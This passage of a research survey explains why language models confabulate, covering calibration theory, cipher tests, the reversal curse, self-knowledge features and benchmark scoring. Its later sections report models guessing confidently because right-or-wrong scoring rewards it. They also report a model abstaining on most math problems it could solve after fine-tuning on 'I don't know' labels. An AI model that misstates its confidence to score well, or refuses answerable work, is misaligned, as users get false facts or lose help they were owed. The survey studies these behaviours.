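In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They took film records from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They copied some records more than others and then drew 10,000 at random, which let them set the singleton rate anywhere from near 0 to near 100%. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, and generated 10,000 records from each model. They counted a generated record as false if it was not among the real ones.

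The share of false records rose roughly linearly, from about 0 to about 50%, as the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%. The slope is only a half because the models became less calibrated as one-off facts became more common, and the theory subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate.

Bigram models are an easy test for the theory because they predict each item from only the previous one, so they can easily join the first half of one real film to the second half of another, whatever the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns report that models using more of the preceding items confabulate less but show the same overall pattern.

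A second experiment kept the singleton rate fixed and made the models miscalibrated on purpose. When 312 of the 5,000 training records (about 6%) were counted twice, confabulation fell by half in some cases. The repetition makes a model overconfident about a few true records, so it produces doubtful ones less often. Repeating all 5,000 has no effect, because their proportions stay the same.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 invented biographies. At a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut confabulation by about 40% in T5-small, a small Google model. The same treatment made two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 worse. Repetition at the start of training helped them, but only by 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's assistants, so its smaller and less predictable improvement is probably the better guide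 to how they would respond. The treatment also stopped T5-small from becoming more accurate when prompted for particular facts, while an untreated copy kept improving.

These results still matter because developers routinely remove duplicates from training text, which turns some repeated facts into singletons. The experiments suggest that a little duplication can be useful, although a model may then bring up the repeated facts unprompted. The paper appeared in *PNAS*, which lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala.

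### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model can avoid confabulation by being badly calibrated only if it also stops producing anything new. They define innovation as the total probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. The theory assumes that the training data is all true, so every confabulation is a new statement. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the model can't tell them apart, almost anything new that it writes will be false.

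Das and Srivastava turn this into a rate. Let K be the largest number of statements that could be true and |U| the number that the training data does not contain. With a probability of at least 1 − γ:

rate of false statements ≥ innovation × (1 − K / (γ|U|))

With a million true statements, a trillion unseen ones and γ at 0.01, at least 99.99% of a model's innovation is false. The formula does not include calibration or the size of the training set. It covers Kalai and Vempala's case, because a calibrated model must innovate whenever the training data leaves anything out. However, when Das and Srivastava restate their result in terms of the missing mass, the guaranteed rate is smaller than Kalai and Vempala's by a factor of K + 1, which makes it almost zero for a million true statements.

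Their experiments support the idea but test it only weakly. They trained word-prediction models on 2,350 short customer reviews, then had a person and four language models judge whether each new text could pass as a review. The share of texts that failed closely matched the share that were new. When they repeated Miao and Kearns's kind of experiment with invented biographies, the two rates were identical, but almost any new combination in such data is bound to be false. Models that looked back three or more items rarely produced anything new.

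Both theories depend on regularity, which fails whenever a model can make an educated guess. For example, first names go in and out of fashion, so a stranger's name is a clue to when they were born. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions no learning method could discover anything, since an unseen statement has almost no chance of being true. Yet while the researchers were doing this work, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

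Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore assume that some unseen statements have a real chance of being true. If that chance is one in two, a model that produces such statements can expect one discovery for every falsehood. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and counted a discovery when a proposal exactly matched a result newer than the model's knowledge. Training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. Miao and Kearns had made models less calibrated in this way on purpose, to reduce confabulation. Suppressing a model's wrong guesses about people's birthdays may therefore also suppress some good guesses about materials.

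### What the theorem blames

In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues attribute the pressure to invent facts to next-word prediction, but in the preprint they state that the analysis does not rely on it and applies to any model that fits the distribution of text. The theorem supports the preprint's wording because its proof uses only the probabilities of complete statements. A program that wrote a whole paragraph in one step would therefore face the same bound if it were equally well calibrated.

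The two descriptions are compatible because next-token training is one way to produce a calibrated fit. A document's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, so training directly on whole documents would minimise the same loss. The next-token objective leads to confabulation because it rewards matching the text's frequencies, not because it takes the text one token at a time. Kalai and Vempala add that this equivalence ignores the computation required. Writing a book takes many drafts, even though anyone can read the finished book aloud in a single pass, so generating an answer word by word may cause errors that this theory leaves out.

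A perfect predictor trained on unlimited true text would give every birthday correctly and make no errors. But a larger corpus reduces errors only if it lowers the singleton rate, and it may not. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, a steady share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. New web pages repeat old facts, but they also add new ones that may appear nowhere else, such as those in obituaries and minutes of town meetings.

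### Citations, and faults in the model itself

This account doesn't explain invented references. Publications are listed on authors' web pages, in CVs, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists, so few of them should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala conclude that inventing references is not statistically necessary. Kalai and colleagues instead attribute invented references to poor models, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

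"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that a poor model can fail even when its training data is complete. A trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model sees only "out of" in both cases, so it gives each ending the same probability for both prompts. If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however many examples it has seen. Letter counting is a modern example. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found one.

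The explanation is reasonable, but "poor model" can be used to explain any error that the singleton rate does not predict. The theorem sets only a lower limit on errors, so invented citations do not contradict it, but they show that it can leave most errors unexplained. Queen and Zou documented that newer models have a much better record with citations. This suggests that the fault was indeed in the models, but it doesn't show whether better pretraining or better post-training fixed it.

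### Whether confabulation is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli made a much broader claim in *Hallucination is inevitable* (2024). According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), their theorems apply to any language model that a computer can run, whatever its design, training data or prompt. Xu and colleagues use an old method called diagonalisation. They number all the possible models and all the questions, then define the right answer to each question as anything other than the reply of the model with the same number, so every model is wrong at least once.

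This proof defines the truth as a function designed to make the models fail, and it needs only one failure. It doesn't estimate how often a model will be wrong about birthdays or anything else. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that such errors can be made too rare to matter. Xu and colleagues also define hallucination very strictly. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), they count any mismatch between the model and the truth. Taken literally, that makes "I don't know" a hallucination whenever an answer exists.

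Kalai and colleagues use a counterexample to reject the claim that confabulation is inevitable. A program never confabulates if it has a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It is badly calibrated as a model of text, as their theorem requires, but that doesn't matter to a user who wants the chemical symbol for gold. In their view, confabulation is inevitable only for well-calibrated base models, and only on arbitrary facts absent from their training text.

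Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works out how much of the impossibility result still holds when a system may abstain. The useful question is then how much the system can answer without ever being wrong. Imamura shows that for some families of yes-or-no questions, no program that always gives some reply can correctly answer every question that has a settled answer.

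A standard example is a hypothetical system that would correctly predict whether any computer program that finishes by printing "yes" or "no" will print "yes" or "no", and would abstain on programs that never finish. Somebody could write a program that runs the system on its own code and then prints the opposite of the prediction, or "yes" if the system abstains. This program always finishes, so the system should have predicted its output, but it either predicted wrongly or abstained.

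Limits of this kind affect only parts of mathematics and software analysis. For example, an algorithm can in principle settle every statement in arithmetic that has addition but no multiplication. The limits do not affect birthdays either, because a program can look up every recorded date in a finite table and abstain for anyone who is not listed.

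## How likely wording pulls answers away from the truth

The singleton rate concerns facts that appear in the training text only once or not at all. But a model can also fail when the information was available in the question or the training text. It can fail to decode a message when the user has supplied both the message and the rule, or correctly name an actor's mother and then be unable to name that woman's son.

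### Ciphers and other tasks with one right answer

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tried to predict which questions a model would struggle with, based on the problem it was trained to solve. They reasoned that a system built to predict web text should do better when the task is more common on the web and when the input and answer are more probable, even if probability has no bearing on which answer is right.

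Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Anyone who can decode one such sentence can decode any other. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages that decoded to ordinary English, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and others that decoded to jumbles such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" It got 51% of the ordinary sentences right and 13% of the jumbles. Other tasks showed similar gaps:

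| What differs | Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy, more probable version | Accuracy, less probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Input | Encoding a sentence in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Translating into a common or a rare form of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

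The choice of cipher mattered even more. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with those shifts and less than 3% of the messages with any other. The probability of the input had little effect on any task except recalling the birthdays of public figures. All five tested models did much worse on that task when the names were less common, as expected from the previous section.

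McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the answer with Bayes' rule. For a given message, the probability of an answer is proportional to a product:

p(answer | message) ∝ p(message | answer) × p(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the message, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. In a cipher, the first factor alone should determine the answer, because it is zero for every answer but one. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero, so the second factor still has some influence. For the test sentence "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons," GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". The two words differ by a single letter in rot-13, where "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq".

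Suppose that a model scores the fit of "chanted" at 0.9 and of "changed" at 0.05, and that "changed" is 50 times as common in such a sentence. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.9 for "chanted" and 2.5 for "changed", so the model chooses "changed", the wrong word, with a probability of about 74%. If it read the letters more accurately and scored the fit of "changed" at 0.01, it would choose "chanted" with a probability of about 64%. A model that can hardly read the cipher can rely only on how common the wording is. Given a message with a shift of ten about a doctor who had founded a university and a newspaper, GPT-4 answered with "To be or not to be".

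These results are weaker evidence about next-token prediction than the paper's title suggests. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models the distribution of text to favour probable answers, and any statistical learner to do better on common tasks. The effect therefore points to fitting the distribution of text, as the calibration theorem does. The training text determines which ciphers count as common. The tested models had also been post-trained as assistants, and McCoy and colleagues left the effect of post-training for future work.

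McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) later tested an early version of o1, a model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* reports that o1's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The rarity of a task affected accuracy much less. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), though it used far more reasoning tokens. A gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order.

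Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the cipher test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the percentages for GPT-4 and o1 are now mainly of historical interest. The nearest recent evidence is mixed. Arithmetic in number bases other than ten is, like the cipher test, a rare version of a common task, and Queen and Zou class the finding that models struggle with it as expired. But *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn unfamiliar languages from a prompt, cites work from 2025 in which models could not reason consistently in shift-cipher text even when they had the rule, though this is a harder task than decoding.

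### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models that have learned "A is B" often can't get from B back to A.

Researchers invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, wrote 30 versions of each fact and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Some facts always appeared with the description first and others always with the name first. When given a description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7% of the time for facts it had seen with the description first, and never for facts it had seen with the name first. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders made no difference.

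This is close to a controlled test of the next-token objective. The training sentences contained the right information, so falsehoods in the text can't be the cause. Post-training rewards can't be either, because Berglund and colleagues started from base models. They also measured the model's probabilities directly and found that it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the list, which rules out word-by-word generation. Fine-tuning on a few thousand short documents may differ from pretraining, but Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch.

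The evidence from real people is less clear-cut. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Privacy training might have made GPT-4 reluctant to answer, but base models from Meta's Llama family showed a similar gap. The likely reason is that far more web pages mention Cruise first and then his mother than the reverse. Models can reverse a fact when the prompt contains it, so the failure comes from what they store during training.

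The next-token training loss suggests why. For the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", the loss includes the probability of "Abyssal" given "Uriah Hawthorne composed". It doesn't include the probability of "Uriah" given *Abyssal Melodies*, because the model predicts each token only from those before it. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theoretical analysis by Zhu and colleagues showing that training can strengthen a model's link from A to B without strengthening the link from B to A. In their simplified one-layer model, the probability of the forward answer approaches one, while the probability of the reverse answer stays no better than chance.

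### Training in other orders

If one-way prediction causes the curse, training in both directions should weaken it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried this by using each training text twice, once as written and once with its words in reverse order, keeping names and some other phrases intact. The resulting models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing. They still predicted one token after another, so the fault lies in predicting in a single direction, and next-token training can avoid it if the text runs both ways. Adding more ordinary text is a poor substitute, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

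Changing the training objective also helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. On a reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence, but a fine-tuning method designed to avoid the curse raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

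A more radical alternative is the masked diffusion model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in each text, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on either side. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied two large masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Such models show the reversal curse much less than comparable left-to-right models.

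The obvious explanation is that hiding the name in "A is B" teaches the model to find A from B. Jeon and colleagues argue that this is incomplete. The model has practised with B to the right of the blank, whereas the reversed question, "B is …", puts B to the left, and nothing in the objective guarantees that the skill will carry over. They trace the transfer to the network's design. In a one-layer model, the amount by which B raises the score of A is

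α × Y

where Y is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and α is the attention that the blank pays to B. In most current designs, the position of a word affects α but not Y. Training with B on the right therefore strengthens a link that the model can also use when B is on the left, provided that the blank still pays enough attention to B. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together, but only under statistical assumptions that nobody has established for practical models. LLaDA and Dream show patterns consistent with the theory.

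None of these methods gives a model a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several training methods that hide words and found that a model can reverse a fact only if training makes it predict the name it will later have to supply. Measurements inside the models suggest that they store the forward and reverse versions separately. Some failures also remain, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses that attribute them to names being split into fragments and to data that favours one direction.

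Wang and Sun (2026) propose in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that the curse instead arises because models fail to link their various internal representations of the same concept. They report breaking the curse without reversed data and without letting the model look ahead in the text, using a design based on JEPA, in which a network predicts abstract representations instead of words. This complicates the case against left-to-right processing, but it still points to the training objective as a cause, since the design replaces next-token prediction.

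The reversal curse is therefore the best evidence that the next-token objective itself, applied to text in one direction, causes some factual failures. Queen and Zou found the effect weaker in recent models, though not gone, so its practical importance is shrinking. It also explains failures to recall a fact better than it explains confident wrong answers, because a model that can't produce Cruise's name when given Pfeiffer's could still output "I don't know."

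### When the training text is wrong

Some false answers copy errors in the training text. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The web contains many false warnings that this causes arthritis, and a model trained to predict web text may repeat them. The researchers called such answers imitative falsehoods. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

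That last result was surprising at the time, because larger models did better on most other tests. It makes sense if the questions pick out cases where predicting text better means reproducing a myth better. The main cause here is errors in the training text, which models learn to repeat through next-token prediction, so these answers are repeated myths rather than confabulations.

The scores from 2021 are a poor guide to current assistants. Post-training can teach a model to correct well-known myths, and a high score may partly reflect having seen the answers, because the questions have long been public. The underlying problem may still be hard to remove. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on claims labelled as fictional learned them as if they were true. Models could learn a version that kept a negation, but further training tended to undo it. If the same happens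 in pretraining, an article that debunks a myth could help teach it to a model, and removing every page that endorses the myth would not be enough to prevent this.

### Defending a wrong first word

A model may also produce a falsehood because of something it just wrote. Suppose a user asks whether 7,919 is a prime number and the model begins with "No". The number is prime, but the most natural continuation is a factorisation, so the model might write that 7,919 is 13 × 609, which is actually 7,917. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues named this effect snowballing and tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on such questions. The models often gave the wrong answer first and then made false claims to support it. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%.

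Those figures show that the models often had the information needed to reject their own claims. Snowballing is thus the clearest case for blaming word-by-word generation, since the model produces the false factorisation only because it has already written "No". In *Embers of Autoregression*, the preprint of their cipher study, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) likewise listed the inability to change text already produced among the effects of next-word prediction. Training text probably contributes too. Authors seldom publish an answer that starts with "No", works through the arithmetic and then says "Actually, yes", because they correct their drafts first.

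Reasoning models largely avoid the original trap because they can try some divisions before answering yes or no. But they may still stick to a bad plan. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how often models abandon an approach partway through. On one set of puzzles, GPT-4o did so in only about 1.5% to 3% of attempts. Across the tests, answers that followed a change of approach were usually less accurate than the rest. Models may change approach mainly on problems they find hard, so this doesn't show that reconsidering does harm. The two outside models in this test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are also well behind today's systems.

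### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned the worry about early mistakes into a general argument against models that write token by token. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts it, if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that an answer of n tokens is entirely correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that a 100-token answer is entirely correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 1,000 tokens, the probability is about 0.00004. To have a 90% chance of getting a 1,300-token answer entirely right, a model would need an error rate of only about one in every 12,000 tokens.

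The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every token carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the answer. The first assumption is clearly too strong, since almost any model will write "America" after "the United States of". If only ten of the 100 tokens involve a real choice, a 1% risk at each gives about a 90% chance of a correct answer. For this reason, *Beyond Exponential Decay* treats tokens that depend on distant text separately from the others.

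It also argues that if errors compounded uniformly, repeated attempts would fail together, whereas taking the most common of several answers often improves accuracy. This objection is less convincing. Even if each attempt had only a 37% chance of success, the wrong answers might be scattered, so the right one could still be the most common.

Dropping independence doesn't always help the model. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple approximation in which earlier errors make later ones more likely. If q is the risk at the first step and c measures how strongly past errors affect the present, the risk at step t is about

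q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q at 0.1% and c at 0.05, the risk grows to about 1.1% by step 50 and 12.5% by step 100. These values are illustrative, and the formula has not yet been fitted to data. The formula describes what happens after a first mistake, so the chance of a flawless 100-step answer stays at about 90%. LeCun's formula already counts the whole answer as wrong once any error occurs.

Measured results can look worse than his curve. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on long, repetitive tasks with a single correct output. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short sequences, then fell towards zero around a characteristic length, faster than it would if errors were independent. If one mistake already makes a sequence wrong, visible mistakes can't fully explain this drop, so something about the growing length of the task must also raise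 the risk of error.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows mathematically that errors do less harm when each part of a text depends only on nearby parts. In a list of unrelated facts, for instance, one false entry needn't affect the next. The paper's own example is debatable. It says code should withstand errors better than poetry, where one early mistake can spoil the whole poem, but a wrong definition at the top of a program can break everything that uses it.

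The most important assumption is that errors are permanent. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) goes as far as saying that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself. An ordinary model can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. If a model makes an error on 1% of tokens but repairs four out of five of them, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.2%, and the chance that a 100-token answer ends up correct rises from 37% to 82%.

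LeCun's argument therefore identifies a real risk of word-by-word generation but doesn't establish that long answers must fail. It also doesn't depend on the next-token objective, because the same formula would apply to a model trained entirely by rewards if it also wrote word by word. Training does affect how well a model recovers from mistakes. Pretraining gives it no practice with its own mistakes, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias. Reinforcement learning does give it that practice, and a reward for the final answer makes the model more likely to correct its mistakes.

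## How models come to admit or hide that they do not know

Rewarding a model for its final answer can teach it to correct its mistakes, but it can also teach it to guess. To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Experiments suggest that even base models have a rough signal of this kind, but whether the finished assistant uses it when writing an answer depends largely on post-training.

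### Early tests of self-knowledge

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. On questions with lettered answers, the largest model's probabilities for the letters closely matched how often each was right. Replacing one answer with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse. The model chose that option too rarely, even with 20 example questions in the prompt.

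For questions without lettered answers, the researchers had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. With no examples in the prompt, the probability of "true" was usually close to 50%, which is uninformative. With 20 examples, the probability separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. On short questions, it worked even better when the prompt also showed several other answers from the model. Disagreement among those answers is a sign of uncertainty, which semantic entropy also measures.

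Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. A model answered each trivia question 30 times, and if 20 answers were right, the researchers trained it to give that question a probability of two thirds. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions scored 0.86 at separating those it could answer from those it couldn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Trained only on trivia, the model scored 0.93 on arithmetic but about 0.6 on mathematical word problems and on completing stories. Its probabilities were often badly calibrated on these new tasks, and usually too low.

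A model might do well on this test just by learning which questions are hard for everybody. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions depended at least partly on the model's own knowledge.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Later researchers looked for the signal inside the network. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the 2-billion and 9-billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea.

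The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown names. The film title "12 Angry Men" activated a known-name feature, while "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature.

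To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues amplified them while the chat version of the smaller model answered questions about unknown names. Amplifying the unknown-name feature made the model abstain almost every time, and also made it abstain on a question about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the known-name feature reduced abstention slightly and, in one case, led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Abstention fell sharply when the researchers changed the network so that no part of it could activate the unknown-name feature.

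The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Certain parts of the network attend to a name to retrieve the facts stored with it, and amplifying the feature made them attend less to the name.

The researchers found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the features controlled abstention in the chat model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The amplification was extreme, at about twice the strength of all the normal activity at that point in the network, so the experiment shows what the features can do more clearly than what they do in ordinary use.

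### How a half-familiar name leads to an invention

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They used the name Michael Batkin, which the model didn't recognise. The model continued the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definite record of him.

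The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, whatever the question, and an unfamiliar name such as Batkin strengthens them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model reply "Basketball" when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

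This arrangement fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. This suppressed the default, so the model guessed a plausible title from Karpathy's field. It declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. It also declined for Karpathy once the researchers had suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough.

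Models are therefore most likely to confabulate about half-familiar names. When a name is very obscure, the model keeps to its default of saying that it does not know. When a name is very famous, the model has usually learned the facts. It may recognise a half-familiar name and answer without having learned enough to be correct. This may help explain invented references, which often attach a made-up title to a real researcher.

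The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and the circuit is only part of the explanation. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model abstain when asked about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

A model can also answer a question despite some internal indication that its answer is likely to be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that an older Gemma chat model had answered instead of abstaining. They found a feature that moderately predicted which answers were wrong, with a score of 0.73 on the same scale. This feature is normally active on text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

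### Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

Post-training can weaken the link between this signal and the model's replies. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers come from people or other models, and these sources may have information that the model lacks. Training the model to give those answers confidently could teach it to answer whether or not it has the facts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They had PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, answer each question in a large factual set 170 times, and classed a question as unknown if no answer was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions.

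The model learned the unknown answers slowly. When the researchers stopped after five to ten passes through the data, it had picked up few of them, and their presence did no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on separate test questions had dropped. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the fine-tuning set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and accuracy is in per cent. Learning unknown examples that make up a tenth of the set lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy fell most when every example was unknown. In that case, on test questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% with early stopping to 55.8% after 50 passes through the set.

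The damage also spread to other kinds of question. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general tendency to answer without support. The new facts may also have displaced old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

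One remedy is to change the training labels. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model trained on the original set answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled set answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers from 57% to 22%, so relabelling prevented about five wrong answers for every right answer lost.

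Developers have adopted both ideas. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining. Google reported that examples of abstention improved Gemma 2's factual accuracy scores, as Ferrando and colleagues note.

However, a model trained on "I don't know" labels may abstain on many questions it could answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fine-tuned a model on factual questions in much the same way and then tested it on school mathematics problems. The model had solved 83% of these problems before the training, but it abstained on 91% of them afterward.

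### Why a guess always pays under right-or-wrong marking

Most tests, and many of the rewards used in reinforcement learning, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining scores zero, so guessing wins whenever p is above zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point. If a wrong answer instead costs L points, a guess is worth more than abstaining when

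p − L(1 − p) > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing is worthwhile only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 points raise the threshold to 75% and 90%. The net score that Artificial Analysis publishes uses a penalty of 1. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. Half a point for "I don't know" has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

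Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench, which uses a ten-point scale, may give an unhelpful "I don't know" a 3 or 4 and a fair answer that contains invented facts a 5 or 6.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect on rankings. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The later GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, and it abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, but it led because it guessed more often. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

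These results show that common tests favour models that guess. They don't measure how much confabulation developers have caused by choosing models on such tests. Measuring that would require comparing models that differ only in their rewards.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that developers keep the existing tests but state the scoring rule in each question. They call this an open rubric. A model can then guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large, as a student would in an exam.

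A February 2026 experiment with four then-recent models on SimpleQA tested whether an open rubric would encourage a developer to adopt a simple check against confabulation. In this check, the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

The right and wrong answers in this table are from questions that did not mention scoring, and the percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores. The last column shows the average score per question when the prompt offered half credit for abstaining, converted to the equivalent scale that deducts 1 point for a wrong answer.

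| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Score with stated penalty, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | about 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | about 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | about 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
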